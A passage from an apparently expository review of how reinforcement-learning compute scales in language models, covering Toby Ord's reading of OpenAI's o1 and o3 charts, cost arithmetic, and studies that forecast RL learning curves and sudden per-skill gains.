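A later chart supports Ord's reading. OpenAI showed it at the launch of o3, and in it the pass rate on another version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold, or about 15.5 points per tenfold increase. The first three tenfold increases came from training o1 and the last from training o3. Ord also found that o3, with about ten times as much RL as o1, needed only about a third as many tokens for the same performance. This fits his reading too, because if RL has half the slope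 of inference, a tenfold increase in RL should be worth a 3.2-fold increase in inference. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 was similar, as it would be if GPT-5 had used another ten times as much RL, but OpenAI has not published how much RL it used.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes and that Ord was reading slopes from a handful of points. Ord's November version partly answers this. It includes another copy of the o1 charts, marked with relative amounts of compute, which confirms that both axes span a factor of about 100. Relative amounts are enough to compare slopes, but the absolute amounts are still missing, so outsiders cannot tell from the charts how much compute the RL used.

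Epoch AI raises a more serious objection, that the slope depends on how developers do RL. In one study, the pass rate rose more than twice as steeply with a newer training recipe as with a common method, though the training runs were much smaller than those for o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to economize on RL while it was a small part of the total cost, and developers have probably found better methods and training problems since. If OpenAI doubled the slope, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold.

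The charts show steady improvement in the pass rate over several tenfold increases in RL compute. But Ord fitted his lines after OpenAI had trained the models, and he used results from one company on one kind of test. He takes the straight stretch to be the middle of an S-shaped curve, which implies that both lines will eventually level off.

### From 10,000 to a million

Ord then compares RL with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Two earlier estimates, one by Andy Jones and one by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, suggest that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about a thousandfold increase in inference compute, or three tenfold increases. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, matching one GPT generation would take six, or a million times as much RL compute.

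This estimate is much less secure than the comparison between the two lines. Jones studied board games, and Ord himself calls the result an educated guess. The estimate also multiplies two ratios in an exponent, so small errors in them can change it greatly. If inference needed 1.25 times as many tenfold steps as pretraining, instead of 1.5, and RL needed 1.6 times as many as inference, instead of two, the estimate would fall from a million to 10,000.

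Ord's cost argument needs only simple arithmetic. Take the compute used for pretraining as one unit, and add the compute used for RL:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Effect of ten times more RL on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | × 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | × 1.8 |
| 1 | 2 | × 5.5 |
| 10 | 11 | × 9.2 |

At first, a company can increase its RL tenfold while adding little to its total training cost. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining. After that, each tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by nearly ten.

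When the company xAI launched its Grok 4 model in July 2025, it showed a chart suggesting that it already used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He estimated that developers had already multiplied RL compute by roughly a million while at most doubling the total cost of training. From the point where RL and pretraining compute are equal, another millionfold increase in RL compute would multiply the total cost by about half a million, which Ord rounds up to a million. He illustrates this by imagining each of the 200,000 chips used to train Grok 4 replaced with five new data centers as large as the original, which together would use five years of the world's electricity. In his November version, he expected "another jump or two" in reasoning from 10 or 100 times more RL, and then an end to cheap gains.

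If Ord is right, the RL curve could stay smooth against compute while progress per year slowed sharply. RL compute grew very quickly in 2024 and 2025 because it started from almost nothing, and companies could not repeat that growth.

### Why RL might learn slowly

Ord attributes the poor scaling partly to how little information RL provides per unit of compute. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A partly trained model can already predict much of the text, so he estimates that each token teaches it at most about 3 bits for most of pretraining, which corresponds to a loss of about 2.1 in natural logarithms.

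A single pass or fail for a whole attempt provides far less. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the result carries

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is 1 bit when $p$ is 50%, 0.47 when it is 10%, and 0.08 when it is 1%. Ord assumes that attempts in the training of early reasoning models ran to more than 10,000 tokens, which leaves less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take people an hour or more, he suggests a million tokens per attempt. The limit for pretraining would then be between 30,000 and three million times higher than the limit for RL.

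These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. A model may not absorb everything pretraining offers, and the exact wording of a hasty web comment is much less useful than knowing whether a solution worked. Developers could also award partial credit in reinforcement learning, which carries more information than a pass or fail.

One reader of Ord's analysis pointed out that a constant inefficiency could not explain the shallow slope. Suppose that the pass rate in some efficient method is $a+b\log_{10}C$, where $C$ is compute, and that RL always needs $k$ times as much compute for the same result. The pass rate for RL is then

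$$a+b\log_{10}(C/k)=(a-b\log_{10}k)+b\log_{10}C$$

The line moves down by $b\log_{10}k$, but each tenfold increase in compute still adds $b$ points. For the slope to fall, RL must become less efficient as training goes on. Ord accepted that his explanation did not quite account for the shape of the charts.

The reader suggested that longer attempts might be part of the answer, and Ord worked out how. In DeepSeek's training of R1, attempts grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps, at a roughly constant rate of one token per step. If the length of an attempt is proportional to the number of steps so far, the total compute after $n$ steps grows as $n^2$. A hundredfold increase in compute then gives only ten times as many steps. If the pass rate rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against compute is half what it would be if attempts stayed the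 same length.

Ord was unsure of this calculation, which rests on some large assumptions. It also assumes that the slope for RL is half the slope for pretraining, whereas the o1 charts show that it is half the slope for inference. These are equivalent only if inference scales as well as pretraining, which contradicts the estimates behind his millionfold figure.

The reader also suggested that RL compute had grown much faster than the supply of good training problems. A model that trains repeatedly on too few problems may improve on them without improving as much on the test. As RL becomes expensive, companies have more reason to spend money on problems too, and the slope might steepen again. The reader guessed that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold steps as pretraining, rather than three times as many. A gain worth one GPT generation would then take between 1,000 and 10,000 times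 as much RL compute, which is still expensive but far less than a million times as much. Keeping attempts short might reduce the compute needed further.

Ord suspects that the scarcity of information in RL limits the breadth of what models learn more than the depth. Earlier game-playing systems trained by RL passed the best humans with no visible change in the slope of their learning curves, but training on one game usually did not help with another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects developers never had in mind, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised even the people who released them. Ord expects RL to produce fewer such surprises and its gains to be concentrated in the skills developers choose to train.

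*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) gives an example of this unevenness. A program can easily check whether an AI system has bought the right item on a website, yet models have learned to use computers more slowly than they have learned to code. One reason may be that a developer can run a thousand identical attempts at a coding problem, but cannot send a thousand AI systems through the same checkout on a real shopping site. Developers can build copies of websites for practice, but this takes a lot of work. So even if RL curves are smooth on suitable problems, they may not exist for many tasks that matter.

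### Longer reasoning and new abilities

Ord claims that RL helps mostly by making longer reasoning useful. As evidence, he compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably derived from it. Sonnet 3.7 did somewhat better with the same number of tokens, but most of its improvement came from being able to make good use of about 30 times as many.

A commenter objected that this misses the main purpose of RL. A model's performance eventually stops improving with more inference compute, and RL may raise the level at which it stops. If so, no amount of extra inference would let the older model catch up. The commenter asked whether a version of Grok 4 without its RL could match the finished model by thinking 100 times as long. Epoch AI agrees that RL has let models do some tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference, including many of the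 long tasks in METR's tests.

This limits Ord's exchange rate, which he measured where both routes were still raising the pass rate. It doesn't apply to a problem where one of them has stopped working. Ord replied that he agrees RL makes additional inference useful, but that his point is about cost. A company pays for training once but pays for long reasoning every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI grants that RL does not seem to let models do much more within each token, so harder tasks still require long outputs.

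Ord doubts that customers will pay the rising cost of inference. Many pay about a dollar a day for AI, he noted, and a thousandfold increase in inference would raise that to a thousand dollars. The commenter replied that a system able to do much longer tasks would be worth much more. This seems more plausible for businesses than for ordinary subscribers, and Ord allows that it might hold in some areas, such as coding. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* also raises the possibility of a threshold, where a single $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. The high price might then limit how widely people used the system without limiting its most important effects.

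The price of a given ability also falls over time. Epoch AI estimates that it drops very roughly five to ten times a year, as companies train smaller models to imitate larger ones, shorten their reasoning and buy better chips. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions. By December, GPT-5.2 could do it with about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, which is still roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI cautions that small models may do better on benchmarks than in real work, and that capable models may only be able to get so small. These savings weaken the case for a lasting cost burden, but the first users of each new ability would still pay the high price.

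### Ord's later forecasts

Tremlett and Ord (2026) invited questions about this work in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026. Ord's answers were more moderate than the starkest passages of his analysis. He did not expect companies to stop scaling RL, and suggested they might divide their compute between pretraining, RL and inference in a ratio of about 3:1:2, with pretraining's share falling as high-quality text runs out. He expected compute scaling's contribution to AI progress to fall by about half, though not at a constant rate.

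Ord also allowed that new methods might keep arriving in time to replace exhausted ones. The long-term trend would then be a series of S-curves, each taking over as the last flattened, as happened with Moore's law, the decades-long growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Alexander takes a similar position but treats this as the best forecast, while Ord treats it only as a possibility. They disagree about whether the next method will arrive on time, which cannot be determined from the pretraining curves or the o1 charts.

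Ord expected only a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought RL compute could still grow about tenfold before it equaled pretraining compute, and that companies could afford another tenfold increase after that. The lack of a slowdown in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against his forecast, although Wiblin (2026) reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that signs of acceleration had accumulated by August.

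In an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord told Wiblin (2026) that his median date for transformative AI was 2038, but that he could not rule out its arrival within nine months. By transformative AI he means AI that is capable of taking over the world and at least doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. He thinks AI systems improving their successors will probably not cause an intelligence explosion, but he finds one credible. In his view, much depends on whether AI research consists mainly of small adjustments that gradually raise performance, which current models may be able to make, or also needs rare creative ideas of a kind they have not yet produced.

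## How well reinforcement-learning curves have been forecast

Ord drew his lines through OpenAI's charts after the training was over. A harder test is to fit a curve to the early part of an RL run, extend it, and then keep training to check the forecast. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI training chip running for an hour). Their forecasts were accurate for stable runs but covered only the last stretch of improvement. Later studies have tried to forecast across model sizes, from pretraining to RL, and over larger increases in compute.

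### An S-shaped curve

Most of the team worked at Meta, and their main experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems as a test. After every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each test problem, and the share of correct attempts gave one point on the curve. The formula they fitted to these points was

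$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the RL compute in GPU-hours and $R(C)$ is the pass rate after that much training. $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ determines how steeply the curve climbs.

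In an invented example, a model starts at 20%, the ceiling is 61%, $B$ is 2 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 4,000 GPU-hours. After 2,000 hours, $(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B$ is 4, so the model has made a fifth of its total gain of 41 points and is at 28%. It reaches 41% at 4,000 hours, 53% at 8,000 and 59% at 16,000. Another doubling, to 32,000 hours, adds less than two points.

When $B$ is 2, a ninefold increase in compute takes the model from 10% of its total gain to 90%. Most of Khatri and colleagues' fitted values were close to 2, so nearly all the improvement in those runs came within about one tenfold increase in compute. The pass rate in the o1 and o3 charts rises much more slowly, climbing steadily over four tenfold increases. Those charts must therefore reflect a much smaller $B$, or changes in the models, problems and methods along the way.

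Researchers usually fit a power law to pretraining loss, and Khatri and colleagues tried the equivalent for pass rates, $R = A - D/C^B$, where $D$ is another constant. Fitted to their longest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 100%. When they left out everything before 5,000 hours, the estimated ceiling fell to 74%. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% both times, and the run leveled off near 65%, so a forecaster using the power law would have badly overestimated it. The two formulas are almost identical well above $C_{\text{mid}}$, but forecasters usually have to work from earlier data, where the formulas differ.

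### Forecasting the end of a run

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and forecast the pass rate up to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and forecast up to 45,000. Both runs stayed close to the forecast, as did a series of 16,000-GPU-hour runs forecast from their first 8,000 GPU-hours and a run that combined mathematics with programming. Three repeats of one run gave fitted ceilings so similar that the team put the margin of error at two percentage points.

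These forecasts extend only two to three times beyond the fitted data, whereas OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered a factor of up to 10,000. They were also easier than the distances suggest, because both models had already made most of their gains when the forecasts began. A forecast of no further improvement would have been nearly as accurate. According to the fitted constants, the 8-billion-parameter model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and would have made 98% by 100,000, a rise of at most about three percentage points whatever its initial pass rate. The larger model had made about 90% of its gain when its forecast began and had at most six points left to gain.

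The stability of the fitted ceiling is better evidence for the method. For the longest run, it stayed between 64.5% and 65.5% whether the team included or excluded the early data, and whether they ended the fit at 50,000 hours or used the whole run. But all these fits included data from after the curve had begun to flatten.

The team normally left the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the training problems, out of the curve fit. The pass rate rises quickly during this period before settling onto the S-shaped curve. Leaving the period out made almost no difference in the longest run, but it mattered more for unstable methods, which often stalled early or deviated from the curve.

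### When the recipe changes

The accurate forecasts came from runs whose recipe, the full set of choices about how to run the training, was stable. Khatri and colleagues built theirs, ScaleRL, from existing methods after comparing many alternatives. A recipe modeled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, and the team's own starting recipe after about 3,500. The model's attempts had grown so long that many hit the length limit. Once the limit cut off 10% to 15% of attempts, performance usually fell and did not recover unless someone intervened.

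The S-shaped formula can only rise toward its ceiling, so it could not have predicted these failures. A forecaster would have needed another measurement, such as the share of attempts that were cut off. The team found that a rise in this share was a reliable warning. Cut-off attempts did not explain every failure, however. Runs with one published method suddenly got worse partway through training, and the researchers found no error in their code. Restarting from an earlier saved copy worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for the larger one.

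Even the ceiling depends on technical details. In large RL systems, one group of chips generates the model's attempts and another adjusts its parameters. The groups run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. When the team reduced this mismatch by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the fitted ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Removing this fix from the finished ScaleRL recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, probably because other parts of the recipe had already made training more stable. But anyone forecasting from the original recipe would have mistaken a numerical problem for the limit of what the model could learn.

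Some changes raise the ceiling but slow early progress. When the team increased the maximum length of an attempt from about 14,000 tokens to about 32,000, the ceiling rose from 61% to 64.5%, but the compute needed to reach half the total gain rose from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 11,300. A short comparison would have favored the 14,000-token limit, despite its lower ceiling. In slides for the ICLR 2026 conference, Khatri and colleagues warn that longer training cannot make up for a recipe's low ceiling.

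A curve fitted to one recipe therefore does not predict how much a better recipe would add. Progress in RL over several years could include many recipe improvements, and it would be smooth only if they were small or arrived regularly.

The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. On outside benchmarks, runs with small batches (fewer attempts per training step) soon stopped improving, even while their pass rate on the test problems was still rising. An accurate forecast of that pass rate can therefore be a misleading forecast of mathematical ability. Runs with larger batches avoided this early plateau, and the longest run also improved steadily on AIME.

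Each fit also assumes a fixed model and training data. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) points out that the study therefore gives no guidance on which model to start from or how different training problems would change the curve. According to the article, RL scaling laws are most useful for deciding which method to run for longer. Developers also need to know what happens when they train a larger model, which other researchers have since studied.

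### From smaller models to larger ones

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied RL to models from the Qwen2.5 family, which range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They carried out 63 training runs with about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested the models on 500 others from the same source. Their measure was the failure rate $L$, which is one minus the pass rate. For a model with $N$ parameters, they fitted

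$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N)$$

where $C$ is RL compute, $E(N)$ sets the height of the line and $k(N)$ is its slope. If $k$ is 0.1, ten times the compute multiplies the failure rate by 0.79. A model that fails 60% of the time would then fail 48% of the time, and 38% after another tenfold increase.

Larger models learned faster, but with diminishing returns to size:

$$k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

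A model of size $N_0$ has half the maximum slope, and one four times as large has 80% of it. In the experiments, the gains in slope shrank noticeably beyond 32 billion parameters. With equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion-parameter one at first, because each of its training steps used less compute, so it could take more of them.

Tan and colleagues fitted the formula to models of up to 32 billion parameters and used it to predict how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. They also forecast the later part of individual runs from the early part. Both forecasts matched the results closely, with an $R^2$ above 0.99, which means that the formula accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The formula also fitted models from Meta's Llama 3 family. Unlike ScaleRL, the study includes a successful forecast for a model outside the fitted range. But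 the largest model was only 2.25 times the size of the next, and no larger model in the family was available to check whether the slope really levels off.

Extended far enough, this formula implies that the failure rate will approach zero, whereas Khatri and colleagues saw their longest run level off with about 35% of attempts still failing. The two results are compatible because Tan and colleagues describe their straight line as a feature of the period of rapid improvement. A forecaster could use it to predict further improvement during that period, but not where performance will level off.

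The predictable gains were also narrow. Training on mathematics improved results on other mathematics tests, both easy and hard, but barely helped with programming or science questions. The larger models got worse at logic puzzles. This fits Ord's expectation that RL will mostly improve the skills developers choose to train.

The study gives less support to the idea that RL curves flatten because developers run out of training problems. When Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training the same but reused a smaller set of problems up to 25 times, the 7-billion-parameter model did about as well as without reuse. Its performance clearly dropped only when they reused the problems 100 times. At least in mathematics, a company could therefore train a model on far fewer problems than a single pass would need.

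### From pretraining loss to RL results

Even if we can learn little about RL from smooth pretraining curves, the quality of a model's pretraining might help predict how well it does after RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, where it was practical to repeat both pretraining and RL many times.

They pretrained models of between 5 million and 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human games. The models then learned from examples that give several possible lines of play before the answer. Finally, the researchers used RL to train models of four sizes on chess puzzles, covering 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. A model earned a point only if it found every move of the solution.

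Within the range they studied, each tenfold increase in RL compute added a roughly constant amount to the pass rate, as in the o1 charts. Shen and colleagues combined this with the results of pretraining in one formula:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $L$ is now the pretraining loss, $N$ is model size, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens and $C$ is RL compute. The function $f$ gives the pass rate at a reference amount of RL compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $g$ gives the gain from each further tenfold increase in $C$.

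Models with a lower pretraining loss reached higher pass rates after RL. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orderings matched perfectly, was 0.93 at the lowest reference level and 0.99 at the highest. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. The researchers left out each run in turn and fitted the formula to the others. The formula predicted the missing run well, provided they supplied that run's actual pretraining loss.

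So the pretraining record is useful for forecasting RL, at least in this setting. If developers can predict the loss of a larger model, they may also be able to predict how much it will gain from RL. But they would first need $f$ and $g$, which Shen and colleagues could estimate only by running RL on many models, not from the smooth pretraining curve.

The formula describes only the climb, because few of the runs were long enough to reveal a ceiling. When the researchers tried the S-shaped curve from ScaleRL, they found the ceiling "weakly identified" for most models. The algebra explains why. While $C$ is much smaller than $C_{\text{mid}}$, the S-shaped curve is approximately

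$$R \approx R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{C_{\text{mid}}^{B}}\,C^{B}$$

Early data can therefore determine the fraction but not $A$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ separately, so they can't distinguish a high ceiling reached late from a low ceiling reached early.

Return to the invented model with a ceiling of 61% and a $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 4,000 GPU-hours. Compare it with one that has the same starting point and steepness but a ceiling of 100% and a $C_{\text{mid}}$ of about 5,590:

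| GPU-hours | Pass rate with a ceiling of 61% | Pass rate with a ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22.4% | 22.5% |
| 2,000 | 28.2% | 29.1% |
| 4,000 | 40.5% | 47.1% |
| 16,000 | 58.6% | 91.3% |

At 1,000 hours, a test of 1,000 problems would probably not distinguish the two models. By 16,000 hours, one solves nearly every problem while the other has almost stopped improving. A smooth early curve can therefore be consistent with very different outcomes.

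Only the 20-million-parameter chess models produced enough data for a reliable fit. Their ceilings varied with pretraining loss, which suggests that a forecaster might be able to estimate a ceiling without training all the way to it, but results from one small model size are weak evidence for this.

Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics when they applied RL to 14 versions of one 1-billion-parameter language model, saved at different points in its pretraining. The versions with more pretraining did better after RL and improved faster. Because the researchers tested only one model size, they could not separate the effect of lower loss from that of more training text.

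The choice of measure mattered here too. RL steadily raised the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt. Except in the smallest models trained with RL, it did little to raise the chance of solving the puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, and sometimes lowered it slightly. More pretraining often improved this second measure more than RL did.

### Longer forecasts in games

Researchers studied RL scaling laws in games before they studied them in language models. Andy Jones (2021) trained programs to play board games by playing against themselves. Their Elo rating, a measure of playing strength from chess, rose predictably with training compute, and this relationship changed in a regular way with the size of the game. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) studied games without an opponent and found that the average score could change unevenly as compute grew. They replaced it with "intrinsic performance",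 the least compute needed to train an equally good player. Intrinsic performance changed more smoothly, but it is an amount of compute, so it can't be used on its own to forecast the score a larger run will reach.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, criticize the earlier work for not testing its fitted laws on larger runs. Their Google DeepMind study trained networks from scratch on the shooting game Starpilot and the exploration game Craftax. They fitted performance curves to runs of $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ operations, then tested the curves on runs at ten and a hundred times that upper limit.

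They adapted Elo to games with one player. Every trained agent played the same set of game levels, and the one with the higher score on a level counted as its winner. The win rates gave each agent a rating, which rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for every tenfold increase in compute. In the Elo system, a lead of $d$ points corresponds to a win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

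An agent with ten times the compute would therefore beat its predecessor on about 80% of levels in Starpilot and 78% in Craftax.

At $10^{18}$ operations, the forecasts were within 45 points of the best result in both games. At $10^{19}$, they were about 80 points too high. This is a moderate error, since an agent with the forecast rating would beat one with the actual rating about 61% of the time.

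The errors do suggest that progress was slowing, though. Between $10^{18}$ and $10^{19}$ operations, the fitted lines implied gains of 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, but agents with the recommended network sizes gained only about 210 and 123. With only one tenfold increase in compute in each game, it is hard to tell whether the curves were flattening or the largest runs happened to do poorly.

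Forecasts of the average score were much worse. In Starpilot, a straight line fitted the smaller runs well but did not reliably predict the larger ones. In Craftax, a straight line did not fit even the smaller runs. One reason may be that some achievements earn much more than others, so the average can jump when an agent learns a valuable one. Elo depends only on which agent scored higher on each level, so it is less sensitive to the size of the reward.

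Elo gives these smooth curves but measures only relative performance, so it can show that a larger agent usually beats a smaller one without showing what either can do. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that Elo forecasts may be less useful where the size of a reward has a practical meaning.

In Craftax, a larger network did better than a smaller one at $10^{14}$ operations, worse at $3 \times 10^{14}$, and better again at $10^{15}$, a reversal that the overall trend hides. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the agents were switching between two skills. They first learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting when they found that entering a dungeon earned more reward. Replacing one skill with another takes little extra capacity, so the smaller network could benefit from the additional practice it got for the same compute. Because of this reversal, they left the lowest budget out of the Craftax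 fits for network settings. They argue that one scaling law is unlikely to apply to every RL environment.

The table shows how far each study tried to forecast.

| Study | Fitted to | Tested on | Distance beyond the fit | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours | 2 times the compute | Pass rate |
| Khatri and colleagues, larger model | Up to 16,000 GPU-hours | 45,000 GPU-hours | 2.8 times the compute | Pass rate |
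| Tan and colleagues | Up to 32 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters | 2.25 times the model size | Failure rate |
| Shen and colleagues | All chess runs but one | The remaining run | Mostly within the range | Pass rate |
| Zheng and colleagues | Up to $10^{17}$ operations | $10^{18}$ and $10^{19}$ operations | 10 and 100 times the compute | Elo |

The forecasts that extrapolated furthest used a relative measure and small networks without pretraining. Forecasts of language models' pass rates extrapolated much less far. Some RL curves can therefore be forecast, but these results do not show that anyone can forecast a language model's pass rate across a hundredfold increase in RL compute.

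### Agents and company results

Companies now use RL to train agents, which may take many actions, such as running programs or searching the web, before they receive a score. Both Khatri et al. and Tan et al. leave the scaling of such systems to future research. The chess puzzles are somewhat closer to agents' work, because the model makes a move, sees the opponent's reply and then moves again. But each puzzle has a known solution and ends at the first mistake, whereas an agent working on a large program may have many acceptable ways forward and may discover an error only hours later.

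Some researchers have fitted curves to the performance of agents that have already finished training. *AIRA_2* (2026) models how the performance of AI research agents rises when more agents work in parallel or when they run for longer. Its formula assumes that performance approaches 100% as either the number of agents or the running time grows without limit, so the fit cannot show whether performance would level off below 100%.

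*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares an agent's progress with the strategy of making independent attempts and keeping the best. Making ten times as many attempts always adds 400 Elo points under this strategy. The best of ten attempts beats a single new one ten times out of eleven, since each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, and odds of ten to one correspond to 400 points. An agent that gains less than 400 points from ten times the compute is using it less efficiently than independent attempts would. Both studies concern inference scaling, so they do not show how an agent's ability would grow with more RL.

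Companies may know more about forecasting RL than they publish. Interconnects calls forecasting the learning curve a poorly kept secret among groups scaling up RL. When Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, the company wrote that it tracks how the model scales with pretraining, RL and reasoning at the time of use. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that RL now delivers "smooth, predictable gains". Meta presented the model as the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which each generation tests the approach before the next.

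VibeCodeHQ's blog post *Meta Ships Muse Spark, the First Model From Alexandr Wang's Superintelligence Lab* reports that Meta found that success rates in one attempt and within 16 attempts both rose in proportion to the logarithm of RL compute, and that the gains carried over predictably to held-out tests. The 16-attempt result would contrast with the chess experiments, where RL did little to improve that measure in larger models. But these are Meta's claims about its own training, and VibeCodeHQ adds the condition that the numbers hold up. Even if they do, a straight line on a logarithmic axis would suggest that the model was still on the rising part of the curve, which gives little indication of where performance will level off.

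## Whether a smooth average hides sudden gains in single skills

These forecasts use pass rates averaged over many problems, and a single skill may not follow the average. A model that almost never solves a problem can show no visible progress on it for most of an RL training run, then learn to solve it within a short time. If different skills improve suddenly at different times, the average can still rise smoothly. Experiments have found sudden gains in some settings and steady gains in others.

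### A skill that starts at one success in 10,000

In RL, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and makes 16 attempts at a time during training, the chance that a group contains a success is $1-(1-0.0001)^{16}$, or about one in 625. Successes become more common as the model improves, so learning speeds up.

A simple model shows what this does to the learning curve. Take a policy (the rule that determines how likely each action is) with only two outcomes, success and failure. Its success probability $p$ depends on one adjustable number, $\theta$:

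$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

A small increase in $\theta$ raises $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. Training that follows the exact gradient changes $\theta$ in proportion to this slope, so in suitable units of time $d\theta/dt=p(1-p)$. The success probability then grows at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p(1-p)\,\frac{d\theta}{dt}=p^2(1-p)^2$$

While $p$ is tiny, doubling it makes it grow four times as fast. Integrating the equation gives the time needed to get from $p_0$ to $p_1$:

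$$t=F(p_1)-F(p_0),\qquad F(p)=-\frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{1-p}+2\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Starting from 0.0001, the skill takes about 10,000 time units to reach 10% and only about 27 more to reach 90%.

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) derives equations of this kind for a small system that learns two tasks at once. It also covers training that supplies the correct answer every time, as pretraining does. A single skill then improves at the rate $p(1-p)^2$, which has one factor of $p$ fewer than in RL. The same skill would reach 10% in about 7 units of time and 90% in another 13. The long wait in RL comes from the model having to find its own successes, which it doesn't have to do in pretraining.

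The curve is only an illustration, because it assumes that training follows the exact gradient and that no other skill affects this one. In practice, when successes are rare, an update often depends on a single successful attempt, which makes it very noisy (*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, 2026).

The usual method of dividing scores by their spread also gives rare successes more weight. According to *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026), the size of the update then varies with $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ instead of $p(1-p)$. In the simple model, this would cut the wait to about 195 units, followed by a rise lasting about 11 units. But that calculation assumes groups large enough to contain successes regularly. In a group of 16, the division makes a lone success count about four times as much, so the wait would still be around 2,500 units.

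### How sudden gains can add up to a smooth curve

A rare skill with starting probability $p_0$ takes roughly $1/p_0$ time units to learn. If 500 independent skills have starting probabilities spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a million to one in ten, each tenfold range contains 100 skills. After 1,000 time units, the model has learned the 200 skills that started above one in 1,000. It has learned 300 after 10,000 units and 400 after 100,000.

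Each tenfold increase in training therefore adds 20 percentage points to the average. If every unit of training uses the same compute, the average rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, as in the o1 charts. Yet a skill that started with a pass rate of one in 10,000 goes from 10% to 90% in less than 0.3% of its training. At 10,000 units of training, usually no skill is in that range. The average can therefore rise smoothly while the one skill that matters changes abruptly.

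This resembles the quantization account of pretraining, but here the spread comes from the skills' starting probabilities instead of their frequency in text. This spread may not be even. If most skills started at similar probabilities, the average would rise steeply. A gap in the starting probabilities would produce a plateau, and a bell-shaped spread could produce an S-shaped curve like the one used for ScaleRL. So we can't tell from a straight line or S-curve whether the individual skills improved suddenly or gradually.

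Researchers can check whether a smooth average hides sudden gains by tracking each problem separately. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained for 20 passes over 2,048 mathematics problems. Among problems with similar initial pass rates, the model improved steadily on some, barely changed on some, and got worse on others. The starting probability alone therefore doesn't determine when a real model will learn a skill, unlike in the simple equation.

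### Sudden learning in experiments

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report the clearest example of a jump. They use "grokking" to mean a sudden improvement after a long plateau. They based a set of programming problems on Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. The researchers invented both the syntax and the problems, so models could not have seen the solutions during pretraining.

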